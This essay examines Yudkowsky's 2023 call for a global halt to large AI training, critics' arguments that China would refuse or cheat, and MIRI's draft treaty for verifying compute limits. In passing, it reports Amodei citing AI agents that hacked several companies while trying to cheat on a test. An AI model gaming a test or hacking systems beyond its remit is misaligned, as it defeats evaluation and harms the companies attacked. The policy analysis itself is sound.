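# Would China Join a Global AI Shutdown? Yudkowsky's 2023 Proposal and Its Critics

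## What Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 and the part it gave China

In "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough", published in TIME on 29 March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide stop to the training of large AI systems. Under his proposal, participating governments would track sales of the chips needed for such training and, as a last resort, bomb a data centre in a country that had not joined. Yudkowsky is an American decision theorist who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to his TIME author profile, he has worked since 2001 on aligning artificial general intelligence, which means getting an AI with abilities as broad as a person's to pursue the aims people intend, and many regard him as a founder of the field.

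The most common objection to the essay was that China would refuse to join, or would join and cheat. Yudkowsky discussed China in only one sentence of the essay. The rest of what he asked of the country comes from notes he posted on Twitter over the next two days and from a book he published with a colleague in 2025.

Yudkowsky's proposal to stop large training runs targets the physical equipment they need. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) explains how companies produce AI. Its author, Andrea Miotti, runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban. Engineers grow a modern model from enormous quantities of data, rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software. This takes a long computation, called a training run, on many AI chips at once. AI chips are specialised processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The computing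 power they supply is called compute, and engineers count it in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands supplies, and the American firm NVIDIA produces most of the leading designs. The data centres that house the chips draw about as much power as small cities.

### The letter he did not sign

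His essay was a reply to the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that reached the press the same day. The signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They also wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include "all key actors", but they named no country and, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, did not explain how verification would work. They asked for regulators who would track large pools of computing power, a measure that was also part of Yudkowsky's scheme.

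Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was better than nothing and said he respected everyone who had signed the letter. He did not sign because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. The letter focused on AI with "human-competitive" intelligence, while he worried about the superintelligence that would come afterwards, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, and that a laboratory might cross one without noticing.

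He also thought the six months proposed in the letter were too short. The field had taken more than sixty years to get from its founding idea to the models of 2023. He thought that making superintelligence safe could very reasonably take at least half as long, or about thirty years, and that the people doing it could not learn from a first failure because they would be dead. He wrote that he would have backed a six-month moratorium if there had been a plan for surviving that needed only six months, but he knew of none.

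### Why nobody could win

The proposal rests on the premise that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will kill everyone, whatever the builder intended. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares (2025), apply this to any "company or group, anywhere on the planet". The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes their sentence as the assumption behind Yudkowsky's whole stance. On a page of the book's online supplement, *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, they argue that a joint international project would do no better, just as alchemists working together can no more turn lead into gold than one working alone.

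A government that accepts this premise never does worse by stopping. If its rivals stop, building superintelligence is suicide, and if a rival builds it, the government and its people die whether or not they had a programme of their own. But a government that feels sure its rivals will carry on loses nothing by carrying on too. Yudkowsky described many AI researchers as being in this position. They expected a catastrophe, believed that they could not prevent it by quitting, and concluded that they might as well keep working. He called this a collective action problem and wanted the rest of humanity to step in and help solve it. The premise alone gives every government a reason to want an agreement, but no strong reason to stop first.

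### The terms of the halt

Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt that would include governments and armed forces. He considered a single exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and not to the point where it starts to talk or plan. He said he would drop this exception at once if it complicated matters.

He wanted more than a ban on new training runs. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters, the computer farms on which companies train their most powerful models. For whatever training remained, they would set a ceiling on compute and lower it over the years. The ceiling has to fall because training methods improve: if a better algorithm gets the same result from half the operations, a ceiling that stays where it is has in effect doubled. Yudkowsky gave no figure in 2023. (MIRI has since supplied one in a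 draft treaty, where, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the limit for a training run is 10²⁴ FLOP.)

To prevent evasion, governments would also track every GPU sold and immediately make multinational agreements to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad.

The essay became notorious for proposing military enforcement. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, the members should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting conflict, and should be willing to destroy the data centre by airstrike. He wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI ranked above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs. He also wanted nobody to present any of this as a contest of national interests, and he called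 anyone who talked of arms races a fool.

### One sentence on China

Yudkowsky brought up China in the essay just after refusing to exempt armed forces. If the policy starts with the United States, he wrote, then China "needs to see that the U.S. is not seeking an advantage" but is trying to prevent a technology that "can have no true owner" and that will kill everyone in both countries.

He does not say how the Americans would get this across, and a good deal hides in the word "see". For an American halt to bring about a Chinese one in the way he describes, Chinese leaders would have to hold two separate beliefs:

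1. The United States has really stopped, and is not keeping back a programme with which to overtake China.
2. Superintelligence would kill the people of China no matter who built it, and so also if China built it.

Neither belief is enough on its own. A leader who trusts American sincerity but doubts the danger will conclude that the United States has stopped by mistake and that China can take the lead. If he fears superintelligence but suspects a hidden American programme, he would welcome a halt but have no reason to think one is happening.

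The terms of the halt would give China some reason to believe that the United States was sincere. Yudkowsky allowed no exception for the military, and a moratorium that exempted the Pentagon would look to Beijing like a bid for military advantage. Closed clusters and tracked chips would also be easier for an outsider to believe in than a promise. To persuade China that the danger was real, he offered only the argument itself and an encouraging report from friends. They had told him that people outside the AI industry, on first hearing of the extinction risk, tended to say that maybe nobody should build the technology, then. This second-hand evidence about private individuals has little bearing on what the Chinese government, or any other, would conclude when its advisers disagree about the risk and its own companies are building the technology.

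Yudkowsky and Soares later addressed the point more directly in another page of the supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*. They suggest that people who expect a country to break the treaty are picturing leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies. They grant that some state might be reckless enough to take those odds. Compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, a 5 per cent risk of death is worth taking, on average, if the leader values the prize at more than one nineteenth of everything he stands to lose. At a 95 per cent risk, the prize would have to be worth nineteen times what he stands to lose, and it is hard to imagine such a prize. The proposal therefore depends on how likely a few leaders think it is that everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Soares think the theory and evidence rule out the optimistic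 figure, and they admit that it is an open question whether world leaders will come to agree.

### What he added on 30 and 31 March

Critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and some readers thought he was recommending nuclear strikes. He responded in two notes, which later copies of the essay include as addenda.

The note of 30 March is about force in general. People who defy a law go to jail, and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. A treaty that works may likewise mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. Yudkowsky held that writers who propose laws and treaties should admit this openly, and he invited opponents to argue that his own proposal was not worth the harm it might cause. He rejected the word "violence" because people ordinarily use it to distinguish unlawful force from lawful force, and he thought that distinction worth keeping.

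In the note of 31 March, Yudkowsky said that he had not proposed the first use of nuclear weapons and that the taboo against it still made sense to him. He meant that the members of the agreement should destroy a dangerous data centre even if it stood in a nuclear-armed country that threatened to retaliate. They should announce this well beforehand, he argued, because both world wars began when states had been unclear about what would make them fight. He accepted that most international agreements bind only those who sign them, and that an alliance ready to strike an outsider would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

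In the same note, his clearest example of China's role puts it in a coalition with Britain and the United States. If the three came to believe that large training runs carried some risk of annihilating their own populations and everyone else, he wrote, they would not think it in their interest to let Russia build a large GPU farm, even if they knew for certain that Russia would respond to the farm's destruction with nuclear weapons. He thought a plan that needed every country to sign voluntarily would be impossible, but a coalition willing to act against countries outside it might succeed even if Russia never joined.

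So the plan could work without some countries, but it is much less clear that it could work without China. As worded, the threat applies to any nuclear power outside the agreement, so it would cover China if China stayed out and built a large cluster. Yudkowsky worked through the easier case, in which China is among the powers making the threat, but not this one.

In the example, Chinese leaders need only believe in "some risk", a weaker belief than the essay requires of them. That may well be enough to turn them against a Russian cluster, because China would share its danger and get none of the profit, but it is not obviously enough to make them close their own. A government that puts the risk at 5 per cent could, without contradicting itself, want everyone else to stop while it carried on, and nothing in the example rules this out.

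Yudkowsky wrote in the same note that he did not think governments would adopt the policy, and that he expected everyone to die. He had spelled out the policy in case a lot of people one day decided that they would rather live.

### The request in 2025

By the time *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025, the request had grown in some respects. The book's supplement for *Chapter 13* includes a ban on research as well as training, on the ground that further breakthroughs might make superintelligence effectively impossible to stop. It explains that "indefinite" does not mean permanent, because no monitoring regime can last forever and humanity will need some other way out. Military force remains the last resort. The coalition is also larger. In the supplement, the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all treat an attempt to build superintelligence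 as a threat to their own survival, whereas the 2023 note left Russia out. China is a member in both versions. Soares took the same line in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment podcast that discussed how the United States, China and other countries should band together to stop the technology.

The order of events has changed as well. The 2023 essay left room for the United States to go first and for China to draw the right conclusion from watching it. That would have meant a unilateral pause, at least for a time, with one country stopping while its rivals continued. Some advocates still begin there. Miotti, for example, wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and to work with other countries on an international agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares instead ask the major powers to declare that they are willing to halt together, so that no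 country has to stop alone and fall behind. A government that makes such a declaration gives up nothing until the others have agreed, which makes it far easier to ask for, in Washington as much as in Beijing. But because the declaration gives up nothing, it is also weaker evidence to a suspicious rival than closing a data centre would be.

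## Why critics expect China to refuse or cheat, and the replies

People who say China would never go along with a halt may expect it to race ahead while only the United States stops, to refuse an agreement, to sign one and continue in secret, or to reject any terms that leave it permanently behind the United States. A good answer to one of these objections may not answer another, and a fair part of the debate since 2023 has been one side refuting an objection the other had not made.

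### Racing on while America stops

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, raised this worry in a 2023 essay that opposed pauses in general and quoted Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes. She wrote that an ideal pause would bind every country with some potential to build powerful AI, but she expected a real one to bind only one or a few Western countries and to move the work rather than end it. She predicted that illegal laboratories in those countries would use computing power abroad, and that the researchers who cared least about safety would join foreign laboratories, often without leaving home. Governments outside the pause would try to attract investment in the hope of leaping ahead, and as they began to catch up, the pause would have to end.

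That June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen more bluntly called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk the technology posed. His essay mentioned airstrikes on data centres only in passing.

The day after Yudkowsky's essay appeared, an interviewer raised a version of this worry, suggesting that the parties willing to stop would be the ones already most concerned about safety. Yudkowsky replied that he hoped to use the time gained by stopping to find ways of making people more intelligent, but he did not address who would stop.

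Pause campaigners usually reply that they are not asking for a unilateral pause. In Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), a satirical dialogue, a supporter keeps proposing a treaty between America and China, and an opponent keeps answering that a unilateral pause would hand China the future. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" the supporter says, and challenges the opponent to name someone who does. He quotes PauseAI, the largest activist group in the field, which asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. He also quotes David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of protests, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

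Alexander is right about the campaigners, but less so about Yudkowsky's 2023 essay, which did allow for the United States to go first, and about legislators, who can pass laws only for their own country. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, recalls that when the proposers of a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. Noah Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, reported that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of 20 years.

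Belrose predicted that campaigners would get a unilateral pause, though she did not accuse them of wanting one. The best protection against a unilateral pause is Krueger's condition that an American pause begin only when China's does. But this makes any American pause depend on China's agreement.

### Refusing to sign

In April 2023, two weeks after Yudkowsky's essay, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. Meyer (2023), in *China's strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots*, saw the rules as a chance to reconsider the six-month moratorium. Some Western readers went further and took them as a sign that the Chinese government was ready to negotiate a treaty.

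A Chinese writer who uses the name Lao Mein thought that these readers did not understand China. According to Lao Mein, Yudkowsky hoped that China would take part in a pause and had remarked that awareness of AI risk there was where it had been in America a decade earlier. The remark's wording is uncertain because Lao Mein paraphrased it, and it appears in neither the essay nor the notes of 30 and 31 March. The interval is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the same post Lao Mein gives the equivalent American year as 2004. Lao Mein added that the comparison was little comfort anyway, since America in 2004 had not been so different from America in 1954.

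Lao Mein read the draft rules as ordinary domestic regulation. A state can regulate its nuclear power stations without offering to give up its warheads. Lao Mein argued that for a treaty to progress, some Chinese scientist would have to tell a friend in the Politburo that a few fringe American scientists wanted limits on AI and meant well, even though their country was trying to cripple China's AI industry. Lao Mein's main objection was that China wanted to be years ahead of the United States, not level with it, and so "stopping the race now is the same as losing".

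Lao Mein cited no document for this claim about ambition. As one reader pointed out at the time, it is hard to reconcile with the draft rules, whose demands on training data and legal liability would have slowed Chinese companies down. Another reader argued that China need not fear extinction in order to sign. If the Communist Party sees AI as a threat to stability, it should worry about American systems as well as Chinese ones, and might gladly accept limits on both. It would be easier to get China to sign this way than by persuading it of the extinction risk, as Yudkowsky hoped to do, but a party worried about unruly chatbots might lose interest in the treaty once it had learned to control them.

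The point about the Politburo is harder to answer. An argument that persuades American leaders will not necessarily persuade Chinese leaders, who, according to Lao Mein, listen mainly to Chinese experts.

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no country that understood the danger would refuse to join a shutdown. They cite North Korea, which flouted international law to get nuclear weapons but has never fired one at an enemy, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky adds that the United States and the Soviet Union hated each other but still worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons, because both countries' leaders dreaded nuclear war.

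These cases show that governments can cooperate when they share one fear and very little else, but they give no reason to think that governments will come to share a fear of superintelligence. By the time the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over proliferation, the world had seen Hiroshima, and each government expected retaliation if it struck first. No comparable disaster has shown the danger of superintelligence, and many people believe that whoever builds it first will win outright.

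### Signing and cheating

Belrose thought the economic and military rewards of AI were so large that a country might sign an agreement and covertly continue its research. She rejected the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent because AI would offer a far greater advantage than poison gas. The 1972 convention against biological weapons is a worse precedent, because the Soviet Union joined it and then ran Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people and lasted until the early 1990s.

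China could fail to comply with a treaty even if its leaders meant to honor it, because companies and provinces might not. *Local detours on a narrow path* draws on China's record in regulating technology and finance, and finds many reasons to expect a treaty's mechanisms to fail inside the country.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a recent precedent for using force against a country that cheats. Their main reply, however, is that leaders who expect superintelligence to kill them and their children will keep the treaty sincerely, and that a leader who does not believe this will still hesitate to defy a coalition that does. In Yudkowsky's own example, North Korea steals chips for an unmonitored data centre, and diplomats tell the North Koreans that they are terrifying both the United States and China.

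Iran and North Korea are much weaker than the countries that would confront them. If China cheated, the threat would have to come from a coalition that had just lost one of its two strongest members. China's compliance would therefore depend almost entirely on whether it wanted to comply.

North Korea is also the usual example of a treaty that failed. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and tested a bomb 21 years later, in 2006. But if the treaty accounts for even part of that delay, Yudkowsky could reasonably count it in his favour, because he and Soares want to delay superintelligence and think that eighty years without it might be enough.

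### How much fear, and how much trust

A small example with invented numbers clarifies the disagreement. Two countries each choose whether to race or to halt. If only one races, it scores +10 and the other scores −10. If both race or both halt, each scores 0 because neither gains on the other. If at least one country races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, in which case each scores −1,000 instead.

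Suppose p is 0.5 per cent. Against a rival that halts, racing is worth 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95, compared with 0 for halting. Against a rival that races, racing is worth −5 and halting −14.95. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up with −5 when they could have had 0 by both halting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the world is like this, the critics are right that both sides would break a treaty given the chance, even if they trusted each other completely.

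Once p passes about 1 per cent, each country prefers to halt if the other does. It still prefers to race if the other races, because halting alone would not remove the danger. Halting always gives up 10 × (1 − p), and it removes a danger worth 1,000 × p only if the rival halts too. If q is the chance that the rival will comply, halting is better when q is greater than (1 − p) / (100p).

| Risk of catastrophe (p) | Expected score for racing while the rival halts | Chance of compliance (q) above which halting is better |
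|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +4.95 | none is high enough |
| 1% | −0.1 | 99% |
| 2% | −10.2 | 49% |
| 5% | −40.5 | 19% |
| 20% | −192 | 4% |

The dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics is therefore largely about how great leaders believe the risk is and how much they trust each other. A leader who shared Yudkowsky's view of the danger would need hardly any trust, which may be why he keeps returning in his replies to whether leaders understand it. Many experts' estimates of the risk fall in the middle of the table. Smith cites a 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave human extinction, or something about as bad, a probability of 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.

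But both governments have to believe it. If American leaders put p at 5 per cent and Chinese leaders put it at 0.5 per cent, China will race whatever America does, and if the Americans know this, they will race too.

The example leaves out a lot. A leader who thinks second place means subjugation would value winning at far more than 10, and would need correspondingly more fear or trust before halting. The example also treats the risk as the same whether one country races or both do, which is doubtful. It gives neither country a way to inspect or punish the other, or to slow down without halting. Both countries also score 0 if they halt, as if they had started level, which they did not.

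### Being frozen in second place

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", a three-step plan for a coordinated slowdown, with ways to check that companies complied. According to Smith, Amodei said he had grown more worried because a swarm of AI agents had hacked several companies while trying to cheat on a test, and because AI might soon improve itself without human help. Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the former head of DeepMind, quickly agreed. They were asking for much less than Yudkowsky, since models would keep improving under their plan, but more slowly.

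Smith thought somebody still had to frighten the sceptics properly, and somebody had to frighten China. In the terms of the example, he wanted to raise China's estimate of p. That would give China a reason to want a deal, but not to accept whatever deal America offered. Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place.

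America's current lead over China in AI is less clear than its lead in 2025. Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimated that America had about ten times as much compute as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. He also cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if no chips were smuggled, and ten times as much if smuggling continued as before. If Washington allowed the export of an advanced Nvidia chip then under discussion, the advantage would fall to about two to one. Alexander complained that some of the people who warned most loudly against losing to China supported such sales.

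In May 2026 the Commerce Department cleared Nvidia to sell a different chip, the H200, to ten Chinese technology firms, according to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. If Nvidia has sold them in any quantity, the American lead in compute is smaller than it would have been. In late 2026 the best Chinese open models were some months behind the strongest American ones.

A six-month American pause would use up a quarter to a half of a one-to-two-year lead, and an indefinite pause would use up all of it. A mutual halt would preserve the lead, so Salib and Goldstein expect China to reject it. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue argues from the same gap that China has more to gain from a pause than America does, because China is losing. Which of them is right depends on whether Chinese leaders expect to catch up, since a halt would then take away their chance to win.

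China's strategy, as Alexander describes it, may give it some reason to accept a pause. He reports a plan that some observers call "fast follow". China would spend about ten years building up its own chip industry, accept in the meantime that its models would lag by a year or two, and try to win by applying AI sooner to robots, drones and missile targeting. The pause in his dialogue would stop new training but let both countries keep running their existing models. China could then keep competing to apply AI, where it hopes to win, while the race to train better models, in which it is behind, was on hold. Yudkowsky's terms are harsher because he would shut down the large clusters.

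Alexander infers from the same strategy that Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, because if they did, they could not be so relaxed about an American lead of a year or two. If he is right, they would give up little they value by renouncing superintelligence, but they would also see little need for a treaty.

Salib and Goldstein propose that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal. If that means restricting the supply of chips, Washington could withdraw the licences of May 2026. But the threat would also strengthen the suspicion Lao Mein described in 2023, that Americans who ask for limits on AI are trying to hold China back. And a Chinese government that signed to avoid throttling, but still put the risk from superintelligence at 0.5 per cent, would have a strong reason to cheat.

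### Whether Washington would sign

All four objections assume that America is willing, but Krueger does not. He says he concentrates on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue likewise says Xi Jinping has expressed more concern about the risks than the American government has. As the country in front, America also has an obvious reason to be more reluctant. When reporters asked Donald Trump in September 2026 about a slowdown, he resisted the idea, though Smith mentions rumours that his advisers wanted him to act.

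Xi paid a state visit to Washington later that month. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, had thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible. The outcome was narrow, with the two leaders agreeing on an "incident line" for AI emergencies and extending their trade truce by two months. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, concluded that neither government intended to slow down. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, blamed Washington, Beijing and the AI industry together for the missed opportunity, although he named only Trump in his headline.

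That is better evidence that both governments were unwilling than that Washington was less willing than Beijing. It is not evidence that China would reject a mutual halt, because the United States had not offered one.

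## How cheating would be detected and punished

Washington has not offered Beijing a mutual halt, but researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty for one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) expands the single paragraph on computing power in Yudkowsky's essay into fifteen articles. The researchers describe the treaty's numbers as best guesses that would need more study.

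The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, initially as its only members. The Council could act only by consensus, which gives each country a veto. A technical body would keep the records and coordinate inspections, and each government would keep using its own intelligence agencies to check on the other. Unlike Yudkowsky, Scher and colleagues would keep the large data centres open under inspection so that people could still use existing models.

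Taiwan is an awkward case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it, and that it admit inspectors, as it already does at its nuclear plants.

### Finding the chips

The draft measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared facility open to inspectors. Within 120 days each government would hand over a register of these clusters, listing the chips' location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers, and would update it every 90 days. It would also give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

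Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

A register is only useful if the other side can tell when something is missing from it. Large sites are hard to hide because satellites can pick up their power lines and waste heat. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, where governments would depend on sales records, interviews and informants. Their timetable therefore starts with the largest sites on the first day and allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the treaty itself.

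### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors would also need to distinguish running an existing model from training a new one. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that only run one. Connecting the chips with slow cables would therefore prevent most training but still let operators run models. Inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of an operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

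Scher and colleagues expect tamper-resistant controls inside the chips to take two to five years to develop, and they want inspectors on site continuously until then. Military data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors. Both governments would probably demand this concession, and each would suspect the other of abusing it.

The rules for training depend on the number of operations:

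| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved methods only, with consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

Some models were already above the ceiling when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

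The limit of 16 chips follows from these thresholds. The size of a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed they achieve in practice, times the number of seconds. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low precision that suits AI training, and Scher and colleagues assume that a good operator achieves half of this. The largest unmonitored cluster could therefore perform

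16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

A cluster of 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the 10²⁴ ceiling in two years. A cheat who stayed below 16 chips would therefore need more than two years to reach the ceiling, whereas a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass it in under three hours.

### Why the ceiling has to fall

Those two years are safe only if 10²⁴ operations keep producing models of the same quality, but so far that quality has risen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines models' scores on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. It compares models built by the same recipe to see how much ability extra compute adds, then measures how much ability has risen for other reasons. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year.

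At that rate, a fixed ceiling permits 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as much effective training after three years. To keep its original effect, the ceiling would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s can complete a training run of that size in about three and a half days, and the draft would not require anyone to report it. To make such a run take two years again, regulators would have to limit unmonitored clusters to about a fourteenth of one H100's computing power, which is less than many home computers have.

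The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and the draft treaty relies on an older estimate of threefold, which would give 27 times as much effective training after three years. Some improvements also work only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that barely improves efficiency at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would rule out some of these gains, so the three-year figure of 216 may be too high even if the sixfold estimate is right for the largest models.

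Still, the best models are closer to the ceiling than many people assumed. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. That is at most a hundred times the draft's ceiling. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, developers could fit such a model under the ceiling in about two and a half years, or in about four at the threefold rate. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's very best models could still have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models.

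Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion about ordinary regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ operations, down from the 10²⁶ it had earlier called a starting point, as IT之家 also reported.

Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, China and the United States would both have to agree, so each would have to consent to the halt again every time the ceiling came down.

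### Banning the research

The ceiling cannot keep falling forever, so Scher and colleagues also want to stop the research that makes it fall. They would ban work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Chips also keep improving. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before. Medical and other specialised research could continue.

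Research is harder to monitor than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 using less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the computing power that the draft leaves unmonitored, and Scher considers a cluster of this size effectively undetectable.

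A secret discovery would be of limited use, however, because many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and a larger test needs more chips, which inspectors could find more easily. Inspectors would also check the training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, so a cheat could not use a new method there without revealing it. Few people can do the research. The draft puts the research staff of the leading companies at about 5,000, few enough for governments to interview and track. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls this speculative.

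Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, from searches of buildings to automatic review of computer code, and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. Both depend on people knowing the secret. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a government needs only chips and a copy of a capable model for a secret project. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easy verification would be.

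The number of chips already in use makes such a site harder to rule out. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025. If inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of them, the missing 1 per cent would amount to 160,000, enough to reach the ceiling in under two hours if somebody assembled them in one place. A site that large would be difficult to conceal, but one with 1,600 chips might not be, and it could reach the ceiling in about a week. The stock is also growing quickly, with Broadcom alone shipping the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

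### Relying on China's own regulators

Chinese officials would do most of the searching for hidden chips in China, just as American officials would in the United States. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China in breach of American export rules. The chips' owners have had good reason to keep them out of official records, and a provincial government that wants a local AI industry may not look very hard.

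Beijing has had trouble enforcing a similar ban before. In 2021 it outlawed cryptocurrency mining, which also fills buildings with specialised chips and uses a lot of electricity. By early 2022 about a fifth of the world's bitcoin mining was back in China. The comparison is imperfect, since the government never saw bitcoin mining as a threat to human survival and would probably search harder for something it feared.

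Even if China's leaders are sincere, an American analyst who finds 2,000 unregistered chips in a provincial warehouse cannot easily tell whether Beijing hid them or missed them. The draft tries to reduce this doubt by letting foreign inspectors accompany the searches and compare the register with manufacturers' sales records. Those records are most useful for imported chips, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to check chips made there. Huawei already runs a data centre in Inner Mongolia on its own Ascend chips, though Epoch AI estimates that the centre has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

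Whistleblowers would probably be rarer in China than in the United States. Scher and colleagues would require governments to protect them and offer them and their families asylum, but an engineer at a secret Chinese site would have to trust the government he was exposing or leave the country first. The United States has a freer press and independent courts, so China could learn of American violations more easily than the United States could learn of Chinese ones.

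Imperfect checks could still be useful. In the earlier example, a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent needed only a 19 per cent chance that its rival would comply. Inspections that catch most large violations could plausibly make compliance that likely. They would not persuade a government that considers the risk negligible.

### If the holdout is China

Yudkowsky's precedent for an airstrike is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. After the bombing, Saddam Hussein went on to build a larger, secret nuclear programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.

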